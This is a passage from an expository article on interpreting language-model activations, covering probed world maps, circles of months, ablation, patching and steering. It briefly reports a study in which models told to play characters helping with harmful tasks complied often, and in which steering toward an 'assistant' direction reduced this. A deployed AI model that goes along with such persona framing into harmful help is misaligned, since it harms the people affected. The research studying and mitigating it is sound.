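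He next fitted a circle using the labels, by looking for directions $u$ and $v$ such that the average $\mu_i$ for state $i$ is close to

$$u\cos(2\pi i/8) + v\sin(2\pi i/8) .$$

At layer 11, this circle explained 38% of the variance among the averages, compared with an average of exactly $2/7$, or 29%, over all possible orders of the states. The baseline is this high because eight centred points vary in at most seven dimensions and a fitted circle uses two of them, so 38% is only a modest improvement.

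The ranking of the true order is stronger evidence. Eight states can be placed around a ring in 2,520 orders, and Jerpelea fitted a circle to each. The true order explained more variance than any other, but in both control models it ranked near the middle. The probability that it would rank first by chance is 1 in 2,520, or about 0.5% even if he had picked the best of all 12 layers. The study covers a single ring, one set of eight directions and one teacher model, so it needs repeating with others.

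## Does a circle of months or a map of cities show more than word statistics?

The best-known label-fitted plot of a language model is probably a map of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of place names through Llama-2, fitted a regression from the activations to latitude and longitude, and plotted the predicted positions, coloured by continent. The continents are easy to recognise. They asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent that reflects the real world, and took the map as evidence of the second.

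But superficial statistics also contain a good deal of geography. Writers mention Lyon near Marseille more often than near Osaka, and December near January more often than near June. Later work has measured how much of the map, and of the circles of months in PCA plots, could come from these patterns of word use.

### A world map from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark used 39,585 places from around the world, plus separate sets of places in the United States and New York City. Three other datasets covered the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of songs, books and films, and the dates of newspaper headlines. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and fitted a ridge regression at every layer.

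For the 70-billion-parameter model, the held-out $R^2$ was 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for the United States and only 0.36 for New York City. For dates, it was 0.84 for historical figures, 0.89 for songs, books and films, and 0.75 for headlines. Nonlinear probes barely improved on these scores. Every point on the published map comes from the test set, so the projection was not fitted to the points it displays, unlike the one that makes 50 activations spell HELLO. A plot of PC1 against PC2 would probably not have shown the map, because the first several components separated types of place, such as towns and natural landmarks.

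Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection themselves. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, active for places in that country. A regression that predicts latitude can give the France direction a weight of 46 and the Kenya direction a weight of 0, which are the latitudes of the two countries' centres. With longitude fitted the same way, every French town will be plotted at the centre of France and every Kenyan town at the centre of Kenya. The plot would look like a map, but the regression would have taken the countries' positions from its labels, and the model's activations would contain nothing about where France lies relative to Kenya.

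Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predictions fell closer to the target than its own, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this error was 0.071 when the training data included other places from the same country and 0.164 when it did not. Predictions for the held-out countries were in roughly the right direction from the other countries, but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned some geography, and add that features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

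### Why co-occurrence puts the months on a circle

For static word embeddings, the geometry can be calculated directly from word counts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, do this for months, years and places. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_iP_j$ what it would be if the words were unrelated. The association between them is

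$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} .$$

The association score is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance. Word2vec, the method behind the plot of countries and capitals, roughly amounts to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce these scores. As in the random-walk calculation, PCA needs only the dot products, so the plot of the months follows from a 12-by-12 table of them.

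Suppose the association between two months depends only on the time between them. Because the calendar wraps around from December to January, the table of associations is then circulant, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines, as with Park's grids.

Four seasons are enough to see what happens. Give each season an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

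$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by $(1,0,-1,0)$ or $(0,1,0,-1)$ gives the same vector times 0.8, so both are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.8. The alternating vector $(1,-1,1,-1)$ has eigenvalue 0.2. Centring removes the only other eigenvector, which is constant. PC1 and PC2 therefore hold 44% of the variance each. They put spring on the right, summer at the top, autumn on the left and winter at the bottom, so the seasons lie on a circle in the correct order. PC3 holds the remaining 11% and raises spring and autumn while lowering the other two. In three dimensions, this bends the circle into a saddle shape, like the edge of a Pringle.

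With twelve months there are more waves, and their sizes depend on how quickly the association fades. Karkada and colleagues found that it falls off roughly exponentially in Wikipedia. They measure time so that half a year has length 1, and call the distance over which the association falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) $\sigma$. If the words are evenly spaced and numerous, the pair of components that completes $n$ cycles a year has amplitude

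$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}} .$$

For $\sigma = 1$, this gives the following values.

| Cycles per year | Amplitude | Share of variance held by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 4% |

The first pair of components forms the circle and has 3.7 times as much variance as the second pair. The exact formula for twelve points changes the first two pairs' shares only slightly, to 61% and 17%. A faster decay would change them more. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula for many points gives the first pair only 20%, so a plot of two components would miss most of the structure.

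The closed circle differs from the Lissajous curves of a random walk, where PC1 has four times the variance of PC2. But the calculation used only a table of word counts, without a network that reads sentences or works out dates.

### Years, states and Gemma 2

Unlike months, years do not wrap around, so their waves do not come in pairs with equal variance. For an open sequence with $\sigma = 1$, the corresponding formulas give PC1 about 45% of the variance, PC2 20% and PC3 9%. Plotting the first two components gives a horseshoe whose ends curl slightly inwards, and later components add ripples.

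Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The years from 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has unusually many articles about the wars, which disturb the regular pattern of co-occurrence. A representation of time itself should not bend at those years, so the kinks are good evidence that the curve comes from the text.

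They then recorded activations from Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months again formed a circle and the years an open curve. Two details, however, reflect how the model processes text. "May" lies off the circle in the static embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma this distortion fades over the layers if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Gemma also processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations.

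For maps, the evidence is more qualitative. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the association between two US states decays with the distance between them, and computed the resulting components numerically. The strongest components vary slowly across the country and look similar to those of the word embeddings and of Gemma. But they chose the two settings of the decay by eye, and left out Gemma's first component because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

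The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover coordinates. A regression can add up slow waves to approximate a straight line, such as a line from the earliest year to the latest or from south to north. The bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/r$ for a timeline and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a map, where $r$ is the number of components used. A probe for years or latitudes should therefore work on any vectors that reproduce these co-occurrences, whether or not they come from a language model.

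### The circle without any pair of months

One might expect the circle to depend on passages that mention two months together, such as "from June to August". Karkada and colleagues describe an experiment that removes all sentences of this kind. In practice they set the association between every pair of months to zero in the full table of 25,000 words, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when computing the axes.)

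The circle survives because other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. Suppose that word $i$ is most common at time $t_i$ of the year, and that its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr),$$

where $g$ is a bump that is the same for all seasonal words. If the words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives an association between $i$ and $j$ that depends only on $t_i - t_j$. The table of all seasonal words is then circulant, and the eigenvalues of its slow waves grow in proportion to the number of words. Erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects waves supported by hundreds of other words.

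Karkada and colleagues checked this with a much smaller table of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words. With the associations between months again set to zero, the ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" destroyed the order.

The information in lists of months is also spread over much of the vocabulary, so showing that a model's circle doesn't come from memorised lists would not be enough to rule out word statistics as the explanation.

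### Bach's chords and the night sky

Months have a particularly simple symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries using groups, which here are sets of moves, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. If the moves leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, they determine which shapes the embeddings can take, and the text determines how large each shape is.

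The association between two month names stays about the same when both shift around the calendar by the same number of months. This symmetry is approximate but strong. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the average association for each number of months apart predicted the associations of individual pairs with an $R^2$ of 0.87.

The 24 major and minor chords have a richer symmetry, since they can all be transposed by the same interval or inverted, which turns major chords into minor ones. Storan and colleagues made a table of how often chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales, then averaged the entries that should be equal under this symmetry. The averaged table had 19 distinct values and still captured the original with an $R^2$ of 0.82. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. As the theory predicts, the strongest pair of components placed the major and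 minor chords on two interleaved circles, each in the order of the circle of fifths.

The third case began with language models. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", with X replaced by each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a regression on the top eight principal components could place an object left out of the fit on the celestial sphere, with each model's best median error between 12° and 21°. With prompts about an object's age or discovery, the sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components.

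Storan and colleagues argue that this sphere follows from the same principle. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the components are waves on a sphere. The three slowest waves are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere, and the next five vary twice as fast. The activations of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, and four of the other models had these groups of three and five components in the predicted order. A sphere also appeared in static embeddings made from four old stargazing guides with only 131,000 tokens in total. In these embeddings, the objects' positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with their true positions, compared with 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the objects. For Mistral, the similarity was 0.92.

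The result for the guides is not as surprising as it sounds, because Storan and colleagues chose them from 24 astronomy books for word co-occurrences that correlated with positions in the sky. The large Wikipedia sample showed almost no such correlation. The guides show that word co-occurrences in some text encode a sphere, and the researchers estimate that 32 to 64 times as much such text could produce one as sharp as Mistral's. We still don't know whether Mistral's sphere came from such text, and the theorems apply to word embeddings, not transformer activations.

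### The same probes on static word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the world map more directly. He took the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, kept their split into training and test data, and replaced the activations with static embeddings. He represented each name by the average of its word vectors. A ridge regression on these averages reached an $R^2$ between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding. These scores are for held-out names, so generalising to new names does not require a language model either.

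To see what such a probe might pick up, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western ones were closer to the names of American universities. Neither spelling nor university names state a longitude. (He searched nearly 16,000 words for the strongest correlations, so the lists illustrate the idea and don't test it.)

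Averaging the words in a name is a crude way to represent a place. The average for "Paris, Texas" falls between the vectors for "Paris" and "Texas", and the vector for "Paris" mostly reflects the French capital. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles linked with it. The next table compares the methods on the places and people that have an article vector.

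| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
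| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors reach about the same $R^2$ as Llama-2-7B for death years, but Llama-2 does clearly better for places because it processes the name. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input embeddings over the tokens of each name, the $R^2$ for coordinates was only 0.53 to 0.60.

The comparison with the article vectors is slightly uneven, though. Each vector is already matched to the correct place, which Llama-2 has to infer from the name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Their results show that fixed word associations can support most of the probe's performance once the place has been identified, but not that Llama-2 gets its results in the same way.

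The same control, a static baseline, is useful for colourings unrelated to maps, and it can also show where a language model adds something. Barenholtz applied it to a published direction said to separate descriptions of pain from other sentences. Averaged word vectors made this separation with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. The language models also separated pain from intense positive experiences in every case, but the word vectors did so only weakly.

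### Country or coordinates?

Knowing only which country each place is in is enough to predict coordinates across the whole world with an $R^2$ above 0.9, so a score of 0.9 doesn't show that a model has a detailed map. Barenholtz tested a hypothetical predictor, or oracle, that was given the true country of every place and guessed the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. It reached 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark got from their largest model. Most countries are small compared with the world, so very little of the variation in coordinates lies within them.

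Barenholtz then checked how well each probe ordered places within a country, by subtracting the country averages from both the predictions and the true values. The remaining correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia, and about 0.05 for GloVe. When he replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for its country, removing all the detail within countries, the map became more accurate overall. $R^2$ rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

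These correlations understate what the activations contain, because most of the original regression's score came from getting countries right. Barenholtz also removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on what was left. For Llama-2, this probe's predictions had a within-country correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, so the activations clearly contain information about location within a country. Some of this information overlaps with static embeddings, since removing their contribution lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39.

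The oracle is less informative for death years. Knowing the century gives an $R^2$ of about 1.00, and no representation orders people well within a century. But ordering people within a century is a rather demanding test, because the dataset covers nearly 2,800 years and putting someone in the right century is most of what one would want from a timeline that long.

The oracle also can't show whether the activations contain a map, because a model with a perfect map would encode the countries too. As with France and Kenya, it is still unclear whether the countries were already in the right places in the activations or the regression put them there.

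### Leaving out a continent

Leaving a whole continent out of the fit directly tests whether a regression has only learned a position for each country. If the activations encode latitude and longitude along fixed directions, a regression fitted to four continents should also work on the fifth. If it has only learned country positions, it will have none for the countries on that continent.

Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, and every representation did worse than guessing the average position. For Llama-2-7B, the combined $R^2$ was $-0.22$ for latitude and $-0.64$ for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when he split the places at random. The median error in longitude for the Americas was about 152°, roughly the difference between Kansas and Iran.

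This result is strong evidence against the simplest version of a world map, in which one direction is latitude everywhere and another is longitude, but weaker evidence against maps in general. A regression fitted without the Americas has to predict longitudes outside its training range. If the model represents places by slow waves, as Karkada and colleagues propose, a sum of waves can follow a straight line across the continents in the training data and curve away from that line elsewhere. The same would happen with an orderly but curved map. Gurnee and Tegmark's test was easier because a single missing country usually has neighbours in the training data. Their model did much better than chance on it, but static embeddings might too, since neighbouring countries share vocabulary.

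The language models did have an advantage over static embeddings in predicting dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out one at a time. The combined $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for every static embedding. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years and GloVe's was 183. An $R^2$ of 0.19 is poor, but the difference suggests that the language models' activations are arranged by time somewhat more consistently than the static vectors.

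### 758 kilometres against 2,448

In the table, Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same $R^2$ for places, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so one place misplaced by 10,000 km counts as much as a hundred misplaced by 1,000 km. Pythia seems to locate most places fairly well and a few very badly. Llama-2-7B is more precise, with half of its predictions within 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. Barenholtz tested no model larger than this, while Gurnee and Tegmark drew their map from one ten times the size.

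Someone who believes that language models have world models can point to this precision, to the held-out periods, and to the ordering that remains within countries. Barenholtz would reply that richer word associations might produce all of it, since Llama-2 learned from far more text and takes context into account. He claims only that accurate decoding on held-out names doesn't show that language models have world models, not that they lack them. That seems right, because if a table of co-occurrences can produce much of a result, that result can't be good evidence for anything more.

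But learning word statistics can also produce a model of the world. Lyon and Marseille occur together in text partly because they are close together in France, so a system that compresses the text well may learn a usable map. Whether the vectors are then about the actual cities is a further question. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this depends on a system's causal history and its relation to the world, and that some models trained only on text could qualify, particularly after training on human feedback. On their view, neither a tidy map nor its origin in word statistics would settle the question.

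A better test would separate a place's location from the words its name usually appears with. Barenholtz proposes using items whose described location or date differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. For example, a prompt might describe an invented town called New Marseille, two hours' drive north of Osaka. A fixed vector for the name would still place the town towards France, whereas a model that tracks described locations should place it in Japan.

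Decoding can also understate what a model can do. Gpt-oss-120b had the least decodable sphere of the seven models that Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested. Yet when they asked it directly for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions. The linearly decoded map was far less accurate than the model's own answers, and its role in producing them is unclear.

There is some evidence that language models use their representations of time and space. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B that tracks the release dates of artworks. Fixing it at different values changed the decade in which the model predicted that a song, film or book had appeared. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) also combine probes with causal interventions, and conclude that language models linearly encode the positions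 of objects in a scene. So a circle or map could come from word statistics and still be used in the model's computation. But it may not be as continuous as it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) intervened on a circle of weekdays and found that it behaved more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

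## How can one tell whether the model uses the plotted structure?

GPT-2's activations place the days of the week on a circle, in the right order. This arrangement seems well suited to calendar arithmetic, but GPT-2 can't do it. When Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked it questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it got 8 of 49 right, while guessing would have got about 7.

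A plot or a probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The residual stream carries much of its input forward whether or not a later layer needs it, so some of that information probably goes unused. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to a parallel in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

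Some researchers therefore set a stricter standard for calling a pattern of activity a representation. Lampinen and colleagues take theirs from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who requires that the information can be decoded reliably and that changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. The change must be the expected one because any large enough disturbance changes a model's output. For example, if an experimenter moves an activation from Monday to Wednesday, the answer to "two days from Monday" should become Friday, and the model's behaviour should otherwise stay the same.

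### Ablation, patching and steering

Three kinds of intervention can test whether the model uses a plotted plane. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane, so that $VV^\top x$ is the part of an activation $x$ that lies in the plane.

Ablation removes the differences that the plot shows:

$$x \rightarrow x - VV^\top(x-\bar x).$$

Replacing the plotted coordinates with their average puts every dot on the same spot and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Some experimenters instead remove $VV^\top x$, which sets the coordinates to zero. This can harm performance even if the model doesn't use the plotted variation, because it also removes the average. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, performance depended on the average value of the massive activations but not on their variation.

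The usual control is to ablate a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, but this is often too easy to pass. Three random directions out of 4,096 hold about 0.07% of the variance on average. If the top three principal components hold 30%, ablating them removes about 400 times as much. A fairer control removes equal variance, for example by ablating enough other leading components to total 30%. One can also shift each activation in a random direction by the same distance that the original ablation moved it.

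Patching copies the plotted coordinates from a run on prompt A into a run on prompt B:

$$x_B \rightarrow x_B + VV^\top(x_A-x_B).$$

The model should now answer as if B had A's value of the property. Copying from a prompt with the same value as B should leave the answer unchanged. Replacing the whole activation shows how large the effect could be.

Steering adds a chosen multiple of a direction to an activation, $x \rightarrow x+\alpha v$. The control is to steer with a random direction of the same length. This control matters most for steering because the experimenter can make $\alpha$ large enough to push the activation to values it never reaches in ordinary use.

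Even well-controlled results can mislead. Later parts of a model sometimes compensate for an ablation, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the ablated part. Hu and colleagues compare this with zebra finches, which stop singing properly when researchers suddenly silence one brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. They also note that patching results can depend on how the experimenter alters the prompt and scores the output.

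### Circles for modular addition

The best early evidence that a network computes with a plotted circle came from small networks trained only to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by $m$. In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues found that the embeddings of the numbers formed circles in networks that generalised well.

A circle is useful here because angles wrap around, as remainders do. Put the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/m$. The network can then combine the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ by multiplication:

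$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb .$$

With the matching formula for the sine, this gives the angle of the sum. The network scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. For $m = 113$, the closest wrong answers on a single circle get 99.8% of the correct answer's score, so the network adds the scores from several circles with different values of $w$.

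Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out this algorithm in 2023 from a one-layer transformer trained with $m=113$. Each circle corresponds to one frequency, so they could remove a circle from the computation by deleting its frequency. The network's predictions got worse when they deleted any of the few frequencies it relied on, and improved slightly when they deleted all the others.

The same circle can also support a different algorithm. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described networks that average the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. In complex numbers, the midpoint is

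$$\tfrac12\left(e^{iwa}+e^{iwb}\right) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\; e^{iw(a+b)/2},$$

which lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite. Its distance from the centre depends on $a-b$ and shrinks to nothing when the two points are opposite each other, so this method also needs several circles. The first algorithm is known as the clock and the second as the pizza. A PCA plot of the embeddings may look the same for both, and deleting the circles would ruin both.

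### Moving a weekday round its circle

Engels and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models that can do calendar arithmetic. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions about months and 29 of 49 about weekdays. Mistral 7B correctly answered 125 of the month questions and 31 of the weekday questions.

The researchers took the top five principal components of the activations at the word for the day or month, and fitted a linear probe from these to a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced Monday's point on the circle with Thursday's. They also replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, in case that also encoded the day. They did this 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months, and measured how strongly the model then preferred the answer for the new day or month.

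In the early layers, the change had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The circle's two coordinates are therefore nearly enough to convey to the rest of the model which day the prompt mentions. The change also usually had a larger effect than patching the top five components, though that comparison isn't quite fair because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation in place, including any trace of the original day.

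They also tried points where no day lies, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits with the model using the point's direction to determine the day. It doesn't show that the circle is continuous, and later interventions by Gupta and colleagues suggest seven separate states.

The probe may have created the circle, since its plane was fitted to the labels. Engels and colleagues also found a weekday plane without labels, by clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder. At layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in this unsupervised plane made the new answer about 7 times as likely as the old one, compared with 13 times for the label-fitted plane. When they used both layer 8 planes at layer 6, interventions in the label-fitted plane made the two answers equally likely, but those in the unsupervised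 plane still made the new answer about 10 times as likely as the old one. The unsupervised plane seems closer to something stable in the model.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months in base ten rather than by turning the point around the circle. When asked for the month six months after August, it computes $6+8=14$ and only then converts 14 to February.

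They located the addition with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses optimisation to find a subspace where patching changes the answer as predicted. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the month or the number of months separately with over 95% accuracy. Just after that MLP, their accuracy for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had already combined the two. But they could not reliably find a circle for the answer with probes at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

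Patching between tasks indicated that the model answers months questions by computing an ordinary sum and then converting it to a month. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a months question, the model tended to answer February, the month that 14 wraps around to. Copying from a months question into an ordinary addition prompt produced the sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were off by exactly 100, such as 114. It never made a month more likely. Even when the model had answered the months question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, the patch produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the mistake often came in the conversion to a month.

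The sum also lies on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but none with the period of 12 that a calendar would suggest. Setting 28 neurons to zero, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Feucht and colleagues also steered the calendar answers with probes trained on ordinary addition, although they had to enlarge the circles tenfold to get a clear effect.

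These findings don't contradict Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the word for the month. The model apparently reads the month from that circle and then does the addition elsewhere. Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. An intervention can show that a structure matters without showing what it does. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, so other models may add differently.

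### Characters since the last line break

In text wrapped to a fixed width, a language model has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Six components held 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages formed a helix-like curve. The curve alone is weak evidence, because PCA turns almost any smoothly ordered series into a curve. In a toy calculation, the researchers got a similar rippling curve just by reducing a ring of vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, to five dimensions.

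The interventions are more informative. Ablating the leading components at a single early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. Ablating a random subspace of the same dimension is a weak control, for the reason given above. But general damage would have worsened other predictions too, so this selective effect is good evidence that the model uses these components to predict line breaks.

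The researchers then changed the count itself. In a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count $c$:

$$x \rightarrow x-\mu_{42}+\mu_c .$$

They did this in three adjacent layers and at the last two tokens, setting the count at the earlier token six characters lower. Changing only the six plotted dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

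They also found attention heads that use the curve. These heads keep a similar curve for the width of earlier lines and rotate one curve relative to the other so that each character count matches a slightly larger width. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, because a single head would respond about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

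### The same curve in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have since looked for this curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested seven such models but used no interventions. Five of the seven are shown here.

| Model | Best layer | $R^2$ of a linear probe | PC1–3, share of variance among averages | Line breaks predicted correctly |
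|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% | under 20% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% | 77.9% |

The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score and equally compact curves, but the larger one predicts far more of the line breaks, so a clear count in the activations is evidently not enough to do the task well.

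T-Tech also fitted a period to the rotation in PC1 and PC2. For three of the stronger models, the period was about 155 characters, close to the 150-character lines in the data. The range of the data may have set this period, as it does for curves that PCA produces by itself. Repeating the analysis with 100-character lines would test this, because a period built into the model would stay near 155.

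*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses such a structure to decide where to break lines. The model's average activations at layer 5 formed a helix in their top three principal components, which held 96.8% of the variance. Ablating those components made the model break lines much further from the right place, while ablating a random three-dimensional subspace did not.

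Todd and colleagues then trained the model to make its helix more regular, without scoring its predictions. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6, although the helix hardly became more regular. But when they copied the helix from either trained model into the original one, the error only fell to 12.9.

The same thing happened with months. Training only the circles that represent the two numbers to be added raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the improved circles into the original model gave only 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. The training had therefore changed something outside the plotted planes, and untidy circles can't have been the main cause of the model's mistakes. A model can still need a structure to do a task even if tidying that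 structure barely helps.

### Naming an axis and steering along it

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to the roles a chat model can play, which are much less well defined than a character count. Companies train chat models to speak as a helpful assistant, but users can ask them to play other roles. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 1,200 prompts in each. They averaged each role's activations separately over the responses that fully played the role and those that partly did, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

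Lu and colleagues named the components by looking at the roles at each end. In Llama 3.3 70B, the ghost, the hermit and the bard were at one end of PC1, and the consultant, the reviewer and the evaluator were at the other. The BERT illusion is a warning against naming axes this way, but PC1 passed two checks. First, the roles fell along it in much the same order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Second, when Lu and colleagues projected the model's ordinary assistant responses onto the components, the responses lay very close to one end of the roles' range on PC1, but well inside the range on the next nine components.

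For most of their experiments, they used the difference between the average assistant activation and the average role vector, which they call the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. That is very high for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of almost 45 degrees between them. They recommend that others use the difference of averages too, because PC1 may not match this axis in every model.

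Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to claim a human name or a past, and pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical prose. When a prompt told the models to play a character who would help with something harmful, they complied 65% to 89% of the time without steering, less often when steered towards the assistant, and slightly more often when steered away from it. General damage to the model can't easily explain these opposite effects.

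A gentler intervention changes an activation only when its position along the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$x \rightarrow x - v\,\min(v^\top x-\tau,\ 0).$$

Applying this to a range of middle to late layers cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. So the model uses the direction, though the label "assistant" may not describe everything the direction does. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

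The axis also looks more dominant in the plot than it is in ordinary use. Averaging over 1,200 prompts removes most differences in topic, and choosing hundreds of roles makes character the main difference that remains. On 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the persona components together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and wording of the responses.

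### A patch that opens a dormant path

An intervention can have exactly the expected effect and still be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, and those into an output:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

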